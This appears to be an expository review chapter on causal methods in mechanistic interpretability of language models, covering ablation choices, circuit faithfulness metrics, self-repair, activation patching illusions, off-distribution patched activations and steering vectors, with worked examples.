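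Zero ablation is the right choice for testing what would happen if someone deleted an attention head, for example to make the model smaller. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used it because mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper interprets a large drop in performance only as "necessity under complete removal". Zero is also a natural value for units that are usually off. Mean ablation can produce a state that the network never reaches. For example, if the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle.

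### A feature that depends on head 3 under one ablation only

An independent researcher's 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, shows how far two methods can disagree. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. One of the roughly 16,000 features became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. To find which attention head drove this feature, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts of the form "A B … A", where the model should predict B.

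Setting head 3's output to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the output with its average over the same prompts increased the activation by 7%. For head 6, which had the largest effect on the model's accuracy, zeroing the output reduced the activation by 12% and averaging it increased the activation by 1%. The researcher had drafted an account of a one-head circuit from head 3's zero-ablation result, but dropped it after seeing the other figures.

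The mean ablation does not rule out head 3's involvement, because every prompt contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals repetition on all of them, the average contains that signal and the ablation leaves it in place. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in GPT-2 small by averaging over sentences in which no name occurs twice. The two results for head 3 suggest that the feature depends on the head's average output on these prompts but not on how the output varies between them. Averaging over similar prompts without repetition would help to show whether that average output contains a repetition signal or only a background value that later computation relies on.

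The percentages come from one run on one layer, with one size of autoencoder and no resample ablation. They also measure changes in a feature's activation, so they are weak evidence about whether the model needs head 3 to predict B. When the researcher ablated head 6, the activation of another feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods, so that dependence is easier to believe.

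Zero and mean ablation should agree when a component's average output is close to zero, because the two replacements are then almost the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports this pattern. In five model families with average activations near zero, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Much of the evidence about ablation methods comes from GPT-2, so it may overstate how much the two methods disagree in other models.

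Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Ablating the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reduced performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Ablating five random heads reduced it by 6.0%. In the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation.

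### Circuit scores change with the ablation

Researchers also use ablation to score whole circuits. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, faithfulness is the ablated network's logit difference as a percentage of the intact network's. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, but the score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network.

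Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 87% for their 26 heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated the score with other reasonable choices and got results from below 0% to above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions specified in the circuit. Ablating individual connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did.

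The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, while averaging the two percentages gives 288%, because the second prompt's small denominator gives it a score of 500%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

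Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, to show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in the network gives an attention head only each token's position. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which removes the position information, but not under resampling, which changes nothing because positions are the same in every input. All three automatic search methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same ablation as the search. For the IOI task, they suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that takes this decision as given.

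Later work has found that the search method also matters. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks. Their main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, so a broader finding can hold even when the scores are fragile.

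*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) warns that high accuracy after keeping a set of heads and setting all the others to zero may reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that interfered with the answer. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only a comparison set of heads retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy, but ablating the same set reduced accuracy by only 5.6%.

### Why removing a useful component may change little

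Compensation by other components, such as the backup name movers, can hide part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this kind of compensation on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any other component. If nothing else responded to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect. The self-repair is the difference:

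$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\,\mathrm{DE}.$$

For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

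Some of the repair, possibly 30%, needs no other head or MLP. Before calculating the logits, the network divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\mathrm{DE}.$$

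For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 10, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 if $S/S' = 1.02$. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07 even though the head's direct effect is positive. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises when they set a last-layer head of a small model to zero.

*The Hydra Effect* studied larger ablations in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. When the researchers removed an attention layer near the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so it cannot be the only cause.

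Self-repair can appear to occur when a later component simply has less to cancel, even though no component has taken over the removed one's function. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP always cancels 40% of it. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.6 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.4. Such cancellation is common in networks without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when the previous layer contributes more.

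They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes a related argument about the IOI circuit, attributing its apparent self-repair to opposition already present in the intact model. All seven heads that fit the paper's account of how the response varies with the replacement value provided this kind of opposition. The two explanations differ on the mechanism, but both imply that a small drop after ablation understates what the head contributes in a normal run.

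### Several causes of one outcome

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these findings to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time identifies neither throw as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had not.

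Now suppose that either of two components, A and B, is enough for a network to answer correctly.

| | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

This table fits both overdetermination and preemption if the backup is perfect. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure B's own contribution after removing A, which stays the same under overdetermination but grows under preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and expects ordinary ablation to find A but miss B. This expectation is right only if B replaces A incompletely, as the later layers of Chinchilla 7B do.

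Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. When several components contribute to the same answer, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Removing a single component is most likely to miss its contribution where the combined effect levels off, because a second component then adds little to the effect of the first.

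#### Removing components in groups

Ablating a group of components can reveal causes that single ablations miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the three name movers from GPT-2 small, then measures how much more damage removing each other head does than it did in the intact network. Each ranking's score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the eight known backups, ranking heads by ordinary single ablation scored 0.60, and ranking them by this extra damage scored 0.94. The comparison somewhat favours the conditional method because Wang and colleagues discovered those backups by disabling the name movers.

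Testing every group of components is infeasible. A network with $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, which for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small is about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing all 10,296 pairs is manageable, but there are about 481 million sets of five. Quirke tested all 31 non-empty subsets of each selected group of five heads in three larger models. In some groups, one head accounted for most of the effect, while in others the heads had an effect only together. Exhaustive testing is practical only after a search has narrowed the candidates.

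Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. The researcher removes the component with the largest effect, measures the remaining components in the reduced network, removes whichever now has the largest effect, and repeats. For 144 heads this takes at most 10,440 ablations. The search can find a backup once its primary component is gone, but it may miss two overdetermining causes, because removing either one alone has no effect at the start.

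Ablating a larger group of components also does more general damage, so the random sets used for comparison must be larger too. Sometimes no fair comparison exists. For example, GPT-2 small can still perform indirect object identification (IOI) when any one of its later MLPs is ablated, but not when they are ablated together. The MLPs may be able to compensate for one another on IOI, or the network may be able to do hardly anything without them.

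A null result shows only that removing this component alone, on these prompts and with this replacement, changed the metric by less than a stated amount while the rest of the network was free to respond. To conclude that the network does not use the component, a researcher would also have to rule out a backup component, a saturated metric, and a replacement that left the relevant information in place.

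### Why removing a component may damage too much

A large drop can also mislead, because a component may be necessary for almost everything the network does. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating the circuit for one task and measuring accuracy on another. For task $A$, their specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B,$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit, and $|T|$ is the number of tasks. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, the average gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. Ablating the circuit for a different task did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own, although most of these circuits had passed the necessity test against random components.

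The circuits shared many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six included the same 14 MLPs and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

A component that every task relies on is necessary for each of them, but it would be wrong to describe it as a mechanism specific to one task. Li and Subramani note that such sharing may be useful, since a model that reuses the same operations may generalise better.

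Quirke's selectivity score for a set of heads is the damage that ablating them does to the target task minus the largest damage it does to any other task tested. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating five heads lowered the log probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875 and did at most 0.486 of damage to any other task tested. Thirteen of 18 combinations of model and task yielded a cleanly selective set of heads. Subtracting the largest damage is stricter than subtracting the average, but either score covers only the tasks in the comparison. With a wider set of controls, Quirke found that one Qwen head that had seemed specific to arithmetic also affected other output.

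The replacement itself can also cause the damage. A later component may respond badly to an unusual value, and the drop then includes its errors as well as the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. A logit that falls by more than the head's direct effect may be a sign of breakage, but this also happens when later components use the head's output normally. Repeating the test with a different replacement helps distinguish these cases. If the drop appears only with zeros, it may reflect the missing constant or the unusual value, so it does not show that the network needs the head's information about the current input.

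A positive result that passes the random comparison supports the claim that the intact network depends on the component for this behaviour, on these inputs and under this replacement. Showing that the effect is specific to the behaviour also requires a comparison with other tasks, which Huang's five heads did not reliably pass. Ablating them reduced log probability by 0.139 more on copying than on arithmetic, but 7.8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. Huang therefore claims that the heads affect copying more than random heads do, and leaves open what they compute.

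## Testing whether a component is sufficient

Researchers use the word "sufficient" for the results of three different experiments: restoring a component's clean activation in a corrupted run, keeping a set of components while ablating the rest of the network, and adding a vector to an activation to see whether the behaviour appears. A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads fully restores GPT-2 small's performance in a corrupted run of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. But those four heads could hardly produce the correct name if every other attention head were ablated, because no name mover head would be left to copy it.

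| Claim | What the researcher changes | What the rest of the network does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the component repairs a corrupted run | The component's activation, set to its clean value | Processes the corrupted prompt | Share of the lost behaviour that returns |
| The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | Everything outside the circuit, set to ablation values | Contributes nothing specific to the prompt | Share of the intact network's behaviour that remains |
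| Adding a vector induces the behaviour | One activation, shifted by $\alpha v$ | Processes a prompt that would not normally produce the behaviour | Increase in the behaviour |

### Repairing a corrupted run

A restoration experiment, also called denoising, measures recovery, which is the repair (patched minus corrupted) divided by the damage (clean minus corrupted). A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that repairs all the damage scores 1. A patch that worsens the damage scores below 0, and one that overshoots the clean run scores above 1.

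Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on a corrupted prompt in which Mary is the giver. Patching one head raises it to −0.9, so the recovery is

$$\frac{-0.9 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = \frac{2.6}{7} \approx 0.37.$$

Patching the head closes over a third of the gap, although the network still gives "John" the higher logit. If the corrupted prompt instead contained three unrelated names, the corrupted logit difference would be about 0. If the patch again added 2.6, the recovery would be 2.6/3.5, or 0.74. The patch adds the same amount in both cases, but the score doubles because the gap is half as large.

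The measured recovery also depends on the metric. If the two names are the only possible answers, the probability of "Mary" in the first example is 0.97 in the clean run, 0.03 in the corrupted run and 0.29 after the patch, which is a recovery of 0.28. Suppose another head also adds 2.6 to the logit difference. Patching both heads raises the probability to 0.85, a recovery of 0.87, although their separate recoveries add up to only 0.55. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the heads interact, even though their effects on the logit difference just add.

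Zhang and Nanda's 2023 experiments show how much these choices affected published findings. Kevin Meng and colleagues had reported in 2022 that language models recall facts, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, mainly in MLPs in the early-middle layers. They had corrupted the subject's name with random noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of facts. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it largely disappeared when they swapped in another subject instead. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

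On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise, so noise does not always exaggerate the peak. But noise can damage the mechanism that the patch is supposed to restart. After noise, the name movers in GPT-2 small split their attention almost evenly, with average weights of 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery of 1.04 when the corrupted prompt had a swapped name, but only 0.49 when it had noise. The heads and the patched values were the same in both cases, so the lower score reflects the state of the name movers more than the S-inhibition heads.

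In the factual recall experiments, the choice of metric could reverse the conclusion about where in the sentence the important computation happens. With noise corruption, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but 0.77 times when they measured logit difference. The choice of words to corrupt also matters. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name mover heads, but changing the two names in the opening clause revealed all three with almost every combination of method and metric.

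Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum, depending on how many layers they patched. The curve that turns logits into probabilities may explain part of this gap, but the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum under other combinations of corruption and metric. The layers may work together, or restoring a whole block may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In both cases, the score measures the effect of restoring the whole block rather than just the layer at its centre.

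### Running a circuit alone

In a faithfulness test, the researcher tests a circuit alone by ablating everything outside it. This test is stricter than a restoration experiment in one respect, because components outside the circuit can't supply prompt-specific information.

Restoring a component in a corrupted run can recover the clean output even if that component is not sufficient alone. Suppose the output is $A \times B$, where $A$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and $B$ is 1 on both. Restoring $A$ in the corrupted run fully recovers the clean output, and restoring $B$ does nothing. A circuit test instead keeps $A$ and ablates $B$. Setting $B$ to zero makes the output 0, so $A$ alone is not sufficient. Setting $B$ to its average, which is 1, leaves the output unchanged, so $A$ alone scores 100%. Because $B$ is the same on both prompts, restoration and mean ablation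 both leave it at 1, and only zero ablation shows that the output depends on it.

A faithful circuit may still leave out components that the full network uses, such as backups, or include some that do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their circuit for completeness and minimality.

### Inducing a behaviour

A steering experiment starts with prompts that do not produce the behaviour. The researcher obtains a direction $v$ from other prompts, chooses a layer and a strength $\alpha$ on a validation set, adds $\alpha v$ to the activation, and measures the behaviour on new prompts. The direction is often a difference between average activations, but it can also be the weight vector of a linear probe. Barez and colleagues regard steering as a causal test for probes. If steering along the probe's direction consistently changes the behaviour, they count this as evidence that the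 representation influences the behaviour.

Producing a behavior by adding a direction to a network's activations does not show that the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs, or that its activations normally move nearly as far along it. Similarly, an external electric current can make a leg muscle contract, but people walk without one.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal representation of this bit but left the written text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the flipped state on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same rank had this effect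 on about 2% of items.

When Shih and colleagues kept the flipped state and changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match. They had therefore changed a value that the model uses in later computation, since a vector that only favoured one answer would not have this effect.

Steering the model with a function vector, which is an average of attention-head outputs from prompts that demonstrate a task, produced the target state on 64.3% of new examples in the first version of the task. At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit, so the vector did not write the same internal state directly, though later layers might convert the rest of the vector into that state. Judged by outputs alone, the steering would look like a slightly weaker version of the earlier edit.

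For ordinary tasks, such as English-to-Spanish translation, nobody knows the update rule, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction. If steering recreates the activation that the model naturally has when it performs the task, copying in the natural activation should work too. They copied activations from prompts with correctly answered worked examples into the same prompts with the answers shuffled. Copying the last token's activation at the chosen layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and every later one.

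The steering vectors achieved 82% of the reference effect for translation in a Llama model and 54% for turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model, but they were 26 and 77 times as long as the median natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. When scaled down to the natural length, they had about as little effect as the single-layer copy. The experiment shows that a vector can induce a behaviour without recreating the natural activation at the layer where the researcher adds it. It doesn't show how common such oversized vectors are, because Shih and colleagues picked both settings for how well steering worked there.

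To study how steering works, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of vectors that change whether a model refuses a request. Vectors from different methods, added at the same layer, worked through functionally interchangeable circuits. Freezing every attention score during steering reduced performance by only 8.83% across three model families, so the vectors mostly changed what the heads copied rather than where they attended. These results describe the steered model, so a researcher would have to intervene on ordinary refusals to find out whether the same circuits produce them.

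### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Restoration experiments have a similar problem when the researcher patches a direction instead of a whole component. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the network does not use on either prompt.

For a unit vector $v$, patching along one direction gives

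$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + \big(v^\top h_{\text{clean}} - v^\top h_{\text{corrupted}}\big)\,v.$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its corrupted value.

Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, where $h_1$ has no effect on later layers and $h_2$ is added to the logit difference. The activation is $(2, 0)$ on the clean prompt and $(-2, 0)$ on the corrupted prompt, so the component contributes 0 to the logit difference on both. The logit difference comes entirely from the rest of the network, which contributes +1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one.

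The coordinate $h_1$ is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the prompt but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ is dormant because it could change the output but stays at zero. Let $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ be the unit vector along the diagonal. The clean activation has projection $\sqrt 2$ on $v$ and the corrupted one has $-\sqrt 2$, so the patch adds $2\sqrt 2\,v = (2,2)$.

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Logit difference | Recovery |
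|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ only | (2, 0) | −1 | 0% |
| $h_2$ only | (−2, 0) | −1 | 0% |
| The whole component | (2, 0) | −1 | 0% |
| The diagonal | (0, 2) | +1 | 100% |

The patch along the diagonal measures a difference in $h_1$ and writes half of it into $h_2$. It achieves full recovery through a component that does nothing in either unpatched run.

#### An illusory direction and a faithful one

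Makelov and colleagues found both kinds of direction in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They looked for the signal the name movers receive about whether the repeated name came first or second. They paired prompts that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening sentence, and a successful patch would make the model answer with the repeated name. They searched for the best direction at the final token, both in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They scored each patch by the percentage by which it reduced the logit difference, so a score above 100% means that the model switched to preferring the repeated name on average.

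| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when they removed the part that the MLP's output weights ignore. Patching the whole MLP activation even strengthened the right answer slightly. The residual stream direction passed both tests. (No part of the residual stream is invisible to every later component, so here they removed the part that the name movers' query weights ignore.)

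Other evidence also supports the residual stream direction. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to it, as the known circuit predicts. These findings are stronger evidence for the direction than the size of the patching effect, because they connect it to the components before and after it.

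An MLP can contain many illusory directions. This one's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions, at least 2,304 of which don't affect the MLP's output. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, their search found a direction with an even larger effect. The direction's existence therefore depends more on the MLP's position between the two groups of heads than on anything the MLP learned.

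The same algebra may explain why researchers can overwrite a fact with a small change to one MLP's output weights, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such an edit closely resembles an intervention along a single direction. Without its disconnected part, this intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

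#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, which can include directions that later weights ignore. In their view, a patch that relies on such a direction reveals something about the geometry of the network's representations.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a good explanation. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The coordinate $h_3$ carries the signal, and patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues removed the part of this direction that the output weights ignore, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the remainder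 raised the output only to 1.8, so the faithful direction failed the test.

That failure depends on the length of the remainder. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and rescaling the remainder to unit length gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to weaken the patch further. The illusory direction in this network, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt 2$, then passes the test too. Because the network has a single output, removing the ignored part and rescaling turns the illusory and faithful directions into the same direction. We therefore can't use this network to settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the axes makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one.

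Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the metric, the percentage reduction in logit difference. The MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Both points are fair, and a paper can easily report both the reduction in logit difference and the percentage of answers flipped.

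Wu and colleagues also criticise a factual recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the other fact's answer. It would need to work on new facts to support a more interesting claim.

The two groups largely agree about IOI. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted on 70% of trials, compared with 4% in the MLP. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. Whatever we call the MLP result, researchers should compare a patch along a direction with a patch of the whole component.

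### Activations that the network would not produce

The patched activation in the two-coordinate example, (0, 2), occurs on neither prompt. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce such activations in almost any network.

Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. One activation lies at the right-hand edge, at $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and another at the top, at $(0, r)$. A patch that takes the horizontal coordinate from one and the vertical coordinate from the other lands at $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

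$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt 2 > r,$$

so it lies outside the disc. In general, coordinate patches are certain to stay inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. The only convex shape with this property is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

The theorem guarantees that some patches produce values outside the natural range, but many others may stay inside it. Copying the entire residual stream at one position gives a value that occurs there naturally. Patching one head out of twelve, however, creates a combination of head outputs that may never occur naturally.

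Grant and colleagues then measured how far three methods shift activations from natural ones in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added mean-difference vectors, replaced activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patched subspaces found by distributed alignment search, which learns which subspace to patch. They compared the altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from one another. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate findings from these methods, because some departures from the natural range do no harm.

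#### Harmless and pernicious departures

A departure $\delta$ is harmless to the next computation if the next weight matrix $W$ ignores it:

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh + W\delta = Wh.$$

A departure is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the patch changes only its size. But whether a departure matters depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer and so undermine a claim about that layer.

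Pernicious departures activate a pathway that no natural input uses. In one example from Grant and colleagues, a small network labels an input "A" if the outputs of three hidden units sum to more than zero. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the input to the third unit is $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit outputs zero on all four.

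The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's input becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units stay inactive. The network now outputs "A", so the steering experiment succeeds if judged by outputs alone, but that output is due solely to a unit that no natural input activates.

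A patched activation that differs from natural ones may also produce abnormal outputs only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, another signal enters at the next layer. The same patched activation still gives "A" when this signal is weak, but it gives a third class, "C", when the signal is between 0.75 and 1. No natural activation would give "C" at those values. Testing a patch in one context could miss this, and nobody can test every context.

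As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for a subspace. Let $\hat h$ be the patched activation and $h_{CL}$ the average of natural activations in which the variables have the values that the patch is meant to produce. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

which favours patches that land near that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

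On artificial data, applying the penalty only to the causally relevant dimensions reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes not used in the search. Across 30 searches, those with more divergence had lower accuracy on new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy.

Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence does not rule out a hidden pathway. The target of the penalty can also be unnatural. In the example above, the two class A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units inactive, so the network would not label it "A". Grant and colleagues also have no general method for distinguishing harmful divergences from harmless ones.

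### One vector, several concepts

Even a vector of natural size may change more than the researcher intended. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that seem to represent one concept can control only that concept. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained sparse autoencoders and linear probes on activations from the language models Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

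The autoencoder features looked well separated because most helped to predict only one concept, although each concept was spread over several features and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. But steering a single feature often affected several concepts, so steering the top feature for tense might also change the sentiment.

The features hardly interacted, in that steering one had nearly the same effect whether or not the researchers also steered another. This doesn't show that each feature is selective, that is, that it affects only one concept. Suppose later layers calculate sentiment from $h_1 + h_2$ and tense from $h_1 - h_2$. Adding 1 to $h_1$ raises both, while adding 1 to $h_2$ raises sentiment and lowers tense. The two effects add up exactly and the two directions are at right angles, yet each direction changes both concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues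 conclude that showing that two features operate in separate spaces is not enough to establish that each will be selective.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger model. The study derived five vectors for traits such as autonomy, persistence and deference. The vectors were nearly orthogonal (largest cosine similarity 0.086), but steering one trait still affected others. Low similarity between vectors is therefore no substitute for measuring their effects on behaviour.

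### Checking a patch or a steering vector

A researcher can compare the edit with natural variation by recording $v^\top h$ on many ordinary prompts and reporting where the edited value falls in that range. If steering works only at many times the natural difference, the result supports a claim about control and not about the model's usual computation. Edits to sparse autoencoder features need extra care because the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation,

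$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values before and after the edit and $D$ converts them back into an activation. A null edit, with $z' = z$, should then leave the output unchanged. This prevents the reconstruction error from contributing to the measured effect, but the new activation may still be unnatural.

Adding random vectors of the same length tests whether any vector of that size would have had the same effect. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to line up with anything the network uses. Vectors built for other tasks provide a stricter test. Shih and colleagues found that the Llama model responded selectively to the vector for its own task, but the Qwen model also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. The Qwen result therefore supports a weaker claim about what the vector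 contains.

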